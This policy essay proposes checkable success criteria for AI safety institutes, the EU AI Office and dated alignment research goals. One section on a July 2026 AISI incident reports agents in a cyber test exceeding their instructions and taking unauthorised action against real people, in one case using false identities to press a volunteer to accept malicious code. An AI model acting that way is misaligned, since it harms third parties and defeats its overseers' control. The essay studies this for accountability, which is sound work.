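In the annual report, DSIT's top official calls AISI the "leading government capability in the world dedicated to AI safety and security research". He mentions the models it tested, the trends report, its agreements with developers, its staff numbers and the standing of Inspect. All but the last are inputs or outputs.

AISI's work falls under "technology you can trust", one of four outcomes that DSIT was pursuing by the end of the year. The only key indicator for that outcome is the share of UK adults who say they have come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, measures this in a survey that asks about roughly 50 kinds of harm. The share was 63 per cent in 2022, 68 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and 66 per cent in 2025. Whether AISI did excellent work or none at all would hardly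 affect this figure. It also isn't a very good measure of online harm, because part of the increase came from adding new kinds of content to the list.

DSIT does better elsewhere in the same report. It had a target for gigabit broadband to reach 85 per cent of premises by the end of 2025, and Ofcom's figure for July was 86 per cent. Its target for 4G mobile coverage was 95 per cent of the UK's land area by December 2025, and the networks met it a year early. Both targets have a measure, a threshold, a date and an outside source for the result. Safety is harder to count than broadband, but DSIT could have used the share of frontier models that AISI tests before release, which is about as easy to count as broadband.

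DSIT changed its outcomes partway through the year. From April to December 2025 it had three, set out in an Outcome Delivery Plan that it agreed internally and did not publish. New ministers then replaced them with the current four, and DSIT reported the year's performance against the new set. It says it is updating its indicators to match. Outsiders still can't tell what, if anything specific, DSIT expected of AISI in April 2025, or whether AISI delivered it. DSIT could have scored the old outcomes as well in a page or two.

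DSIT has commissioned an evaluation of AISI's first two years, which could be much more informative, especially if the evaluators can see what developers did with AISI's findings. The annual report also lists the department's ten principal risks, including the collapse of a research university and long outages of public websites. The list omits the risk that AI companies might stop giving AISI their models, which happened within three months of the report's publication.

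### Seventeen days without access

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The US government then changed its mind, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and by 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days.

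DSIT had counted the access agreements as an achievement in July. They were worth having, but they turned out to depend on a foreign government as well as the companies. A criterion such as "AISI receives at least 80 per cent of frontier models 14 days or more before release" would have shown the drop in access and would also show whether access has fully recovered.

The interruption may also help show what would happen without AISI's early testing. If a company releases a model that AISI didn't see beforehand, AISI can test the public version and compare it with models it did see. Suppose it finds eight serious flaws in each of two models it missed, and an average of three in models it had tested before release. That would suggest its early testing removes about five flaws per model. But two models is a very small sample, and a company in a hurry might skip AISI and also do less testing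 of its own, which would make AISI look more effective than it is. Still, if American agencies had reviewed the models, the comparison would show what AISI adds to their work, which a British minister would want to know when deciding on its budget.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri are sympathetic to AISI and call it highly effective, citing the flaws it has found, the spread of its tools, the experts it has recruited and the ten countries that have set up similar bodies. But they think it should rely less on testing before release, help to build a British industry of independent AI testers, and research ways to verify what AI companies and agents are doing. This may be good advice. If AISI follows it, it will probably test fewer models. It would need to change its criteria before that happens and publish its reasons, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the number fell because AISI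 changed its plans or because it lost access.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that agents in a cyber security test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most they could do.

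Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. AISI, whose original job was to minimise surprise, also said that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

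Experts disagree about what the incident means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and she puts more weight on the human decisions that made the incident possible. Her view implies that AISI mainly learned about its own precautions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, is more worried by the models, because agents from several developers have now taken routes that nobody authorised. If he is right, AISI found a fault that developers urgently need to know about. There is evidence for both views. AISI had set up some prompts wrongly and had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test live, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

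AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That figure excludes however long the agents had been active before anyone noticed, just as DHS's figure for BioWatch excluded the time a filter spends in the sampler. The time from the first unauthorised action to the shutdown would be a better measure of AISI's security.

AISI's next step is the nearest it has come to setting itself a checkable criterion, because outsiders knew in advance what it had to do and what would have to wait until then. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI reported on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security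 Centre and could resume most of its testing.

The criterion still lacked a threshold, since almost any new restriction counts as "tighter". AISI also judged its own work. A drill would fix both problems. The National Cyber Security Centre could have a harmless program attempt forbidden connections from inside AISI's test systems at 20 random times over three months, and publish how many AISI's monitors caught within five minutes. AISI could set the pass mark at 19.

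### The institute's defence

AISI has reasonable excuses for publishing so little about results. Ilott and Leung say that its findings are often too sensitive to release, that there was no playbook for an AI safety institute, and that the science of testing is new. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw, but a poor one to withhold the number of flaws that developers fixed. The newness of the science is a better excuse, because AISI changes its tests as models improve, so a score from 2024 may not be comparable with one from 2026. It could rerun a few old tests every year alongside the new ones, at least until models get perfect scores on them.

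The hardest constraint is that developers give AISI access voluntarily. If AISI announced that a company had ignored six of its warnings, that company might not send its next model. AISI could publish one combined figure for all developers, but there are so few of them that people would guess who was responsible for a bad result. The companies also control much of the evidence. At the Liaison Committee, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A law giving AISI the right to test models would help if it also covered developers' records of what they fixed. Until then, AISI could include a commitment to publish a combined figure in its next access agreements, before either side knows whether the figure will be embarrassing.

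## The US centre, the EU AI Office and the international network

AISI has no statutory basis, so ministers and directors have been free to change its goals. Other public bodies are in a slightly better position. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate its AI Office by 2 August 2028. A bill in the US Congress would require the government to report each year on any goals and metrics it has for the US centre. The international network that connects these bodies has produced joint guidance on testing. Nobody appears to have specified what result would count as success for the US centre, the AI Office or the network.

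### The US centre's tasks

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its strategic vision of May 2024 set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safe practices, and to support institutions and coordination in the field. The institute could hardly have failed to meet any of them, because even one good paper would count as advancing the science and one meeting as supporting coordination.

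In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". A month later, President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it more tasks, which according to NIST included collaborating with leading American developers. The plan also called for meetings at least twice a year for federal agencies and researchers to share what they had learned about evaluating AI. Anyone could check that task by counting the meetings, but it was among the least important.

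By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The table paraphrases the six tasks listed on NIST's home page for the centre.

| Task | What an outsider could tick off | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry with voluntary standards | Whether the guidelines exist | Whether anyone follows them and is more secure as a result |
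| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | The number of agreements and tests | What share of important models the centre tests, and how many dangers it misses |
| Compare American AI with that of adversaries, and track the use of foreign systems | Whether the comparison exists | Whether it is accurate |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | The number of systems examined | How many backdoors the centre misses |
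| Coordinate with other agencies on testing | Very little | How much coordination is enough |
| Represent US interests abroad and "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" | Very little | What counts as dominance |

Even the vaguest of these tasks could have a checkable version. For dominance, the criterion might be that at least half of the international AI standards adopted from 2027 to 2029 start from an American draft. People who disagree about whether that is a good aim could still agree on whether the centre had achieved it. For the backdoors, another agency could hide some in 20 open-weight models and count how many the centre finds.

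### Money before goals

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That money comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, whose explanatory statement provides "up to" $10 million, so the centre could receive less. The statement's paragraph on the centre adopts directions on evaluating American and foreign models but sets no performance measure of its own. Elsewhere in the statement, Congress requires NIST to give quarterly briefings on its semiconductor programme's activities, staffing and spending, and quarterly updates on its building maintenance backlog.

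Congress has since considered giving the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee debated a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he then withdrew. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he admitted nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

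He was probably right, partly because nobody has specified how much work the centre should do. If its job were to test 20 models a year for three kinds of risk, officials could estimate the cost. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $56 million and 93 posts for all of the agency's AI work in 2026. At that rate, $10 million would pay for roughly 17 posts, $20 million for 33, and $100 million for 166. Seventeen people could test a few models well, but they couldn't plausibly do all six tasks properly. Officials using Wholey's method would have found this problem before anyone argued about the budget. The British government made the same mistake when it fixed its cyber programme's funding before it had a strategy.

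### The bill to put the centre into law

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill, would give the centre a legal basis for the first time. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records a vote of 29 to 0 in favour, after members had added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI that does its own research. The text that went to the committee included several duties with dates:

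- The Commerce Secretary must appoint a director within three months.
- The centre must publish a definition of the "frontier systems" it covers within 180 days.
- The Secretary must report to two committees of Congress every year. The report must cover the centre's budget, gaps in its staff, and "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for guiding and evaluating its work.

The last of these is the closest American lawmakers have come to requiring success criteria for the centre, but the word "any" weakens it. If the centre had no metrics, the Secretary could comply by reporting that it had none. A stronger clause would require at least three numerical targets for the coming year and the results against the previous year's targets. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to publish the report.

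A deadline for appointing a director does little to ensure that the centre has one. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. That appointment would have met a three-month deadline, even though he was gone by May. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

One duty in the bill does concern an outcome, since the director would have to assess whether developers are voluntarily adopting the centre's standards. This would be a decent criterion if it had a baseline and a threshold. For example, it could require the share of frontier developers following the centre's guidance on protecting models from theft to rise from 30 to 70 per cent by 2029.

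But outsiders might never see the evidence. Under the bill, the director "may" publish the centre's evaluations, and information from a developer stays confidential unless the developer consents. It is unclear whether this would prevent the centre from publishing a combined figure for all developers, such as the share of reported flaws they fixed. The committee could easily settle that with one sentence.

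ABC News reports that in August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. This means outsiders can no longer see the results of the centre's tests, though they can still count its guidelines.

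Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, neither the centre nor the White House would be a credible judge of the centre's success. GAO, which audited BioWatch, would be a better judge if it could see the unpublished reports.

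A broader proposal, the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), could supply some of the missing data. It has a section on the centre and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, would give outside auditors access to AI companies' materials and have them report their audits to the centre. The centre could use several years of such audits as a baseline, which AISI can't do while it depends on what companies choose to share.

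### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. It is part of the European Commission, which began enforcing more of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. From that date, the office may test general-purpose AI models itself under Article 92 of the Act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that a company may face a fine if it refuses to provide requested information or required access to a model.

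The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate the office (European Commission, *Article 112*, paragraph 5). The table compares this duty with the seven parts of a checkable criterion.

| Part | What paragraph 5 provides |
|---|---|
| Measure | "The functioning of the AI Office", whether its powers are sufficient for its tasks, and whether it needs an upgrade, more enforcement powers and more resources |
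| Baseline | None |
| Threshold | None |
| Date | 2 August 2028 |
| Judge | The Commission, which reports to the European Parliament and the Council |
| Access to data | EU countries and their authorities must give the Commission information on request |
| Rule for revisions | None |

The most serious weakness is that the Commission will be evaluating itself. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission must take account of findings from the Parliament, the Council and other relevant bodies, but it doesn't have to agree with them.

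Most of the questions also ask whether the office needs more power, more money or a higher status. The office could use either poor or good results to argue for more resources. The word "functioning" is broad enough to cover whether AI companies became more careful, but the Commission could also take it to mean staffing and procedures.

Article 112 requires only one evaluation of the office, while several of its other reviews recur every three or four years. Some of the other reports "shall be made public", but paragraph 5, which covers the office, has no such requirement. The Parliament could still publish the report itself.

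### A fixed date and a changing job

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed much of the AI Act in July 2026, including Articles 111 and 113, but not Article 112, so the Commission's evaluation is still due on 2 August 2028. However, the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027, which leaves eight months before the deadline instead of two years. Writing the report will take part of that time, so the Commission may have only three or four months of evidence on those rules, compared with close to two years on general-purpose models.

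The same amendments gave the office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, examine its records, order access to its systems and hire outside auditors. It can also impose daily penalties on companies that resist, of up to 5 per cent of their average daily income or turnover.

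Some of the new duties would make good criteria. If a national authority suspects that one of these companies has broken the rules, it can ask the office to investigate. The office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers. The Commission could publish the number of requests and the share answered on time. The office must also publish its decisions on breaches, including the penalties. These decisions are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because a year without fines could mean either that every company obeyed the law or that nobody checked.

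The Commission still has 20 months to fill in the missing parts, and it can do so without a new law. It could ask the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, to act as judge. It could also publish thresholds by the middle of 2027. These might require that the office, or experts working for it, has tested at least 80 per cent of the models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and that companies correct within six months at least three quarters of the breaches the office finds. Figures from the first year of enforcement could serve as the baseline.

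The Commission must also publish a report on the whole Act by August 2029 that considers whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency. By August 2031 it must assess how enforcement has gone. These reviews would be more useful if the Commission kept the same measures from 2028 onwards.

### Review dates and expiry dates

The American bill, by contrast, has no scheduled evaluation, but the law would expire five years after it took effect. Congress would then have to decide whether to keep the centre, or at least whether to renew its legal basis.

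An expiry date is harder to ignore than a review. The Commission can submit its report in 2028 and carry on as before, whereas the American centre's supporters would need to win a vote. But Congress could let a good centre's legal basis lapse because it was busy, or renew a poor one's because influential committee members supported it, whatever the evidence. Combining an expiry date with a review works better. If GAO had to report on the centre's targets a year before the law expired, members of Congress would have both a deadline and evidence for their decision.

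### The international network

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They agreed to work together on research, testing and guidance, and on including countries at different stages of development. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argued that the network needed goals, deliverables and timelines. This was good advice, because the network, like the American institute, had founding aims that it could hardly fail to meet.

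In December 2025 the international network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. AISI says the network now concentrates on the science of testing AI, which is a narrower aim than safety and should be easier to check. However, DSIT's press release (2025) describes the network's mission as making trust "the foundation of progress", and no test could show whether it had achieved that.

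The network's members met in San Diego that December and later in Seoul, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. The network has since produced at least one clear deliverable, a guide to tests that a computer can run and score. It published the guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026 under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

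It is harder to tell how much the network itself contributed. According to NIST, the early consensus in San Diego reflected many of the American centre's ongoing efforts, including its own draft guide to the same kind of test. The other members might have adopted the American guide anyway, or they might have ignored a guide issued by the United States alone, in which case the network made a real difference. An evaluator could ask each member which guide it used before July 2026 and what it changed afterwards.

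The network's joint testing exercises could provide stronger evidence. In the first, in 2024, the US, the UK and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Exercises like this can show whether different institutes get the same answer. Suppose five institutes run the same test on one model, and their scores range from 48 to 66 per cent. After they adopt the guide, they test another model, and the scores range from 54 to 60 per cent. Narrowing the range from 18 points to six would be good evidence that the guide makes results more consistent. The institutes could still all be wrong in the same way, so they should include some models with planted flaws.

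One target might be a gap of no more than five points by the end of 2027, in an exercise with at least six members. Members would also need to run the exercise both with and without the guide, because their methods might be converging for other reasons.

Consistent tests are of limited use if members can't get access to the models. Both the US and the UK belonged to the network in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. If the members want the network to matter in such a dispute, they could also set a target for access, such as sharing at least six unreleased models a year. The US might well refuse, but the other members would then know the limits of what the network could do for them.

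### When a government changes a body's purpose

Elected governments are entitled to change a public body's purpose, but doing so makes it easy to drop a target the body was about to miss. The revision rule for a checkable criterion covers changes to its wording. When the whole mandate changes, it helps to sort the old criteria by what they measure.

| What the old criterion measures | Example | What to do after the change |
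|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | The share of serious flaws that still work on release day | Score it until the original date |
| Work that continues | The share of frontier models tested for help with biological weapons | Score it until the original date, with the same threshold |
| Work that the government has stopped | Joint tests with another country | Score it up to the day of the change, publish the result, and close it |

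For the last row, the evaluator needs to know whether the body was on course to meet its target. Suppose an institute aims to raise the share of flaws that developers fix from 50 to 80 per cent in two years, and expects to reach 65 per cent after one year, when the government tells it to stop this work. If the share is then 54 per cent, the institute was well behind, and the new mandate may have been a convenient excuse. If it is 70 per cent, the government has ended work that appeared to be succeeding. The institute has to publish its expected halfway figure at the start, because few programmes progress at a steady rate and a figure set afterwards could be chosen to fit the result.

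Staff can't keep working towards a goal that a minister has abolished, so an evaluator should judge them only on the period before the change. Later figures are still useful for assessing the government's decision. If the share of fixed flaws fell to 40 per cent in the second year, that wouldn't prove that the decision was wrong, but the minister should have to explain the fall.

The American centre shows the problem with having no earlier criteria to check an institute against. When Lutnick renamed it, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was partly right, because the centre still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but its international work has changed a great deal. In 2024 the institute aimed to support coordination on AI safety and tested a model jointly with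 the UK before its release. Now one of the centre's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

This argument would be much easier to settle if the institute had counted, from 2024, how many models it tested for biological risks before release and how many of those tests it shared with other countries. If the first number held steady after June 2025 and the second fell to zero, MacKenzie would be right about the testing and wrong about the cooperation. NIST could still work out both numbers from its files, preferably soon, because the centre has already lost staff who would remember what the files leave out.

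A growing mandate causes a different problem. If the AI Office is slow to test general-purpose models, it can now blame its new responsibility for online platforms, perhaps correctly. In 2028 the Commission should report separately on the original tasks and the new ones, with the staff and money for each. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the office was failing at its original job or had taken on too many others.

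## Safety research with a deadline: Superalignment, Safeguarded AI and interpretability

Research on controlling future AI systems is harder to plan than an institute's tests and guidelines, because staff roughly know how to produce those, while nobody knows whether the control problem has a solution. Some research groups have set dates anyway. OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. ARIA, a British research agency, planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees by the end of a programme that runs until late 2027. Anthropic's chief executive wanted tools that examine a model's internal workings to detect most of its problems by 2027. All three have since changed their plans.

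### OpenAI's four-year promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, and then have it work on the rest of the problem using a great deal of computing power.

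Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's computing promise, even though it specified a percentage of a fixed total. OpenAI didn't publish the total, and the wording allowed at least two readings. If the company had secured 100,000 chips, the team could expect either 20,000 of them for all four years or 20 per cent of one year's capacity spread over the four years, which is 5,000 chips at a time. Only someone with OpenAI's internal records could tell whether either amount arrived.

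The research half had no threshold, but Leike and Sutskever wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI could have turned this into a criterion by specifying which researchers. For example, a polling firm could survey 300 authors from two named conferences in July 2027, and OpenAI would succeed if two thirds agreed that the core problems were solved. Experts can be wrong, especially about systems nobody has built yet, but the poll would at least produce an answer.

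The team also had a measure that could have served as a midterm test. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong one gets 90 per cent when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent after learning only from the weak model's flawed answers, it has recovered half of the gap: (75 − 60) / (90 − 60). In the experiments, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2 and performed roughly like GPT-3.5 on language tasks. OpenAI could have set a target of recovering 80 per cent of the gap by mid-2025, on tasks that outsiders chose. Failing would have been informative, but passing would not have settled whether people can supervise AI smarter than they are, because people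 make different mistakes from a weak model.

### What happened to the team and the computing power

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year schedule, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of computing power never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI could have refuted this by publishing the actual share, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

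In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The earlier promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the amount in the new one would grow with the company. But the new promise also covered anything OpenAI classed as safety, such as filters that stop ChatGPT from answering dangerous questions. If OpenAI had doubled its chips from 100,000 to 200,000, the new promise would cover 40,000 chips instead of 20,000, and the company could keep it without using any of them for work on controlling superhuman AI. Altman introduced the new version with "as we said last july", in effect presenting a revised goal as the original.

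OpenAI's best-known dated research goals since then have been about AI capabilities. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail. The first date has passed, but judging whether OpenAI met the goal requires a definition of "intern". The 2023 plan also depended on an automated researcher, but one that would work on safety. If the new one mostly makes models more capable, the problem Superalignment was supposed to solve will become more urgent.

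The July 2027 deadline is seven months away. OpenAI appears neither to have withdrawn it nor to have named anyone to report on it. The company still does alignment research, so it could still have results to report, but the team no longer exists and OpenAI no longer claims to set aside a separate computing budget for the work. It would be better for OpenAI to publish a two-page report in July 2027 than to let the date pass in silence, though silence would be easier. The report would state how much computing power the work received each year and list which of the problems from 2023 now have solutions.

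### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has a budget of £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, according to the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. In the programme's original thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only within limits proved to be safe.

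For an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, along with a safety limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout in any hour.
2. Developers train an AI controller that is designed to be easy to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit, and a small, simple program checks the proof.
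4. If the checks fail while the grid is running, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

Nobody has to trust the system that finds the proof, because the checker rejects wrong proofs. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model, so people still have to make sure the model matches the real grid.

Dalrymple wanted to end the programme with a demonstration in at least one narrow field. The AI system had to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, and full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. He also set an aim for each of three technical areas, and wrote that success in any one would make the programme valuable. These are good aims for research that might fail, because existing operations provide a baseline and he defined partial success before anyone knew the results.

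The choice of judges was weaker because most of them worked inside the programme. Teams working on applications would score the machine learning, and users from across the programme would review the interfaces. ARIA would assess the theory largely by how much participants built on one another's work, which is easy to achieve in a group that ARIA had assembled and planned to bring together every quarter.

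Dalrymple also hoped to change what researchers believe. In one chart, he showed them currently expecting AI with guarantees to take 30 years of research and to generate about 3 per cent of the economic value that unconstrained AI could. A successful programme would change these estimates to 13 years and 6 per cent. He used the figures as assumptions in a model of how countries might cooperate, but ARIA could have measured a baseline by asking 100 researchers for both estimates in 2024, and then repeated the survey in 2027.

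### The £18 million award

The plan included an £18 million grant, nearly a third of the budget, for one organisation to do all the machine learning. ARIA wanted an organisation with credible research ability and robust governance, and it split the selection into two phases. In Phase 1, it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. Phase 2 was open to everyone and had a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025).

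ARIA never chose a winner. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon do much of what the new team was meant to build, and he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. One of them, the chief technology officer Antony Rowstron, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a call.

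Public agencies rarely stop an award this large before spending it, and ARIA deserves credit for doing so. The phases also limited the wasted effort to, at most, five teams' work on proposals, plus the time of anyone who applied without funding. But Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline, which suggests that ARIA had not agreed in advance on what would make it stop. It could have announced that it would cancel the grant if an ordinary frontier model could already turn half of 50 engineers' descriptions into correct mathematical models. Applicants would then have known the risk, and some might have decided not to apply.

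Outsiders can still check the forecast behind the decision. The cancelled area had four objectives: turning experts' knowledge into formal models, reasoning consistently about those models, proving that a plan is safe, and training controllers that others can verify. In late 2027 ARIA could test how many of these an ordinary frontier model can do. ARIA was right to expect the capabilities to arrive without its funding if the model can do three or four. If it can do only one, the grant might have filled a gap, although Dalrymple's decision could still have been sensible given the evidence he had in 2025.

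### The second thesis

ARIA reports that Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme and that Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis, gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write software and prove that it works as intended. The first applications are in cyber security.

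The table lists each original aim, what ARIA did with it, and how a judge could still score it when the programme ends.

| Aim in 2024 | What ARIA did | How to score it at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can model their own systems | Kept the area and gave it more money | Give the tool to 20 engineers and count how many produce a model that a specialist accepts |
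| An AI controller, at least in simulation, with proven safety bounds and better results than uncertified ones | Cancelled the area | Met if any funded team has built one; otherwise missed, with ARIA's reasons beside the verdict |
| An organisation that keeps such a system in real use | Widened the area to include software alone | Name the organisation and the date it started, and list software separately |
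| A scientific consensus that AI with guarantees is a viable path | Turned to making society more resilient | Survey researchers |

ARIA also renumbered the areas. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2024 and now means applications, so someone comparing the final results with the original plan could easily compare the wrong areas. Ammann explains the renumbering in an appendix and links to the old thesis, as a good revision rule would require, but there is no promise to score the old aims as well.

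Ammann's threshold for economic value is probably no lower than the 2024 one, though the figure is smaller. The 2024 demonstration was supposed to be in a field worth billions of pounds in total, while Ammann wants applications worth hundreds of millions a year. At the Treasury's usual discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £200 million a year for 20 years is worth about £2.8 billion today.

The definition of success became vaguer. Success in the narrow sense now means "credible proof points" during the programme, and Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after it ends. Her expectation is plausible, since the tools will be open source by default, but it could excuse almost any result in 2027. She also plans to keep recalibrating what counts as ambitious. That makes sense while AI is changing quickly, as long as ARIA keeps a dated copy of each target.

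The cyber security work should be easier to judge. ARIA is funding "blue teams" to build software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks the results. One precedent is HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified software held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

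A fair score would count both attacks that break a property the blue team had proved and attacks that get in by another route. The first kind means there is a fault in the proof, the checker or the assumptions, whereas with the second the proof may be correct but cover too little. Suppose the red team attacks 20 components, breaks a proved property in one, and gets into six others by routes the proofs did not cover. ARIA could truthfully report that the proofs held in 95 per cent of components, although attackers got into seven.

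### ARIA's account of the change

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lists "pivoting elements of our Safeguarded AI programme" among the year's changes, with the aim of strengthening its technical foundations and tools. This is accurate, but the phrase doesn't show that one of the elements was an £18 million award. ARIA is much more open on its website, where it states that it cancelled the area "as part of a strategic pivot", and the interview explains who decided and why.

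When ARIA sets a target, it can report plainly that it missed it. It aimed to open funding calls for seven new programmes in 2025–26 and opened eight. It also set diversity targets for how it developed them. By its own account, six of the eight met the gender target and only three met the geography target. These targets cover how ARIA launches programmes, which is much easier to count than what the programmes discover. That year it also introduced annual evaluations of its programmes. Publishing even a one-page version for Safeguarded AI would help outsiders more than another description of the pivot.

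Its *Funded projects* page has a similar gap. ARIA marks each theory project "active" or "closed", and at least seven are closed, but "closed" could mean either that the project finished its work or that ARIA stopped it. A third label would separate the two cases.

ARIA's budget rules make stopping easier. It spent £152 million of the £184 million it was allowed in 2025–26, and it says it does not try to spend the maximum. An agency that had to spend its full budget every year would have had a strong reason to award the £18 million anyway.

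ARIA therefore reported a revised goal, with a date and reasons. It has not said that it missed the original demonstration, and it is too early to say so because the programme has another year to run.

### Anthropic's aim for 2027

Interpretability is the study of the internal activity that produces an AI model's answers. Researchers hope to find problems that the answers themselves don't reveal. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

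Amodei's goal of a tool that finds most problems by 2027 is better than most in the field because it concerns an outcome and has a date. But the date is ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean by the start of the year, less than four weeks away, or by the end, almost 13 months away. Amodei also didn't specify which problems count, and nobody can tell whether a tool finds most of them without knowing how many there are.

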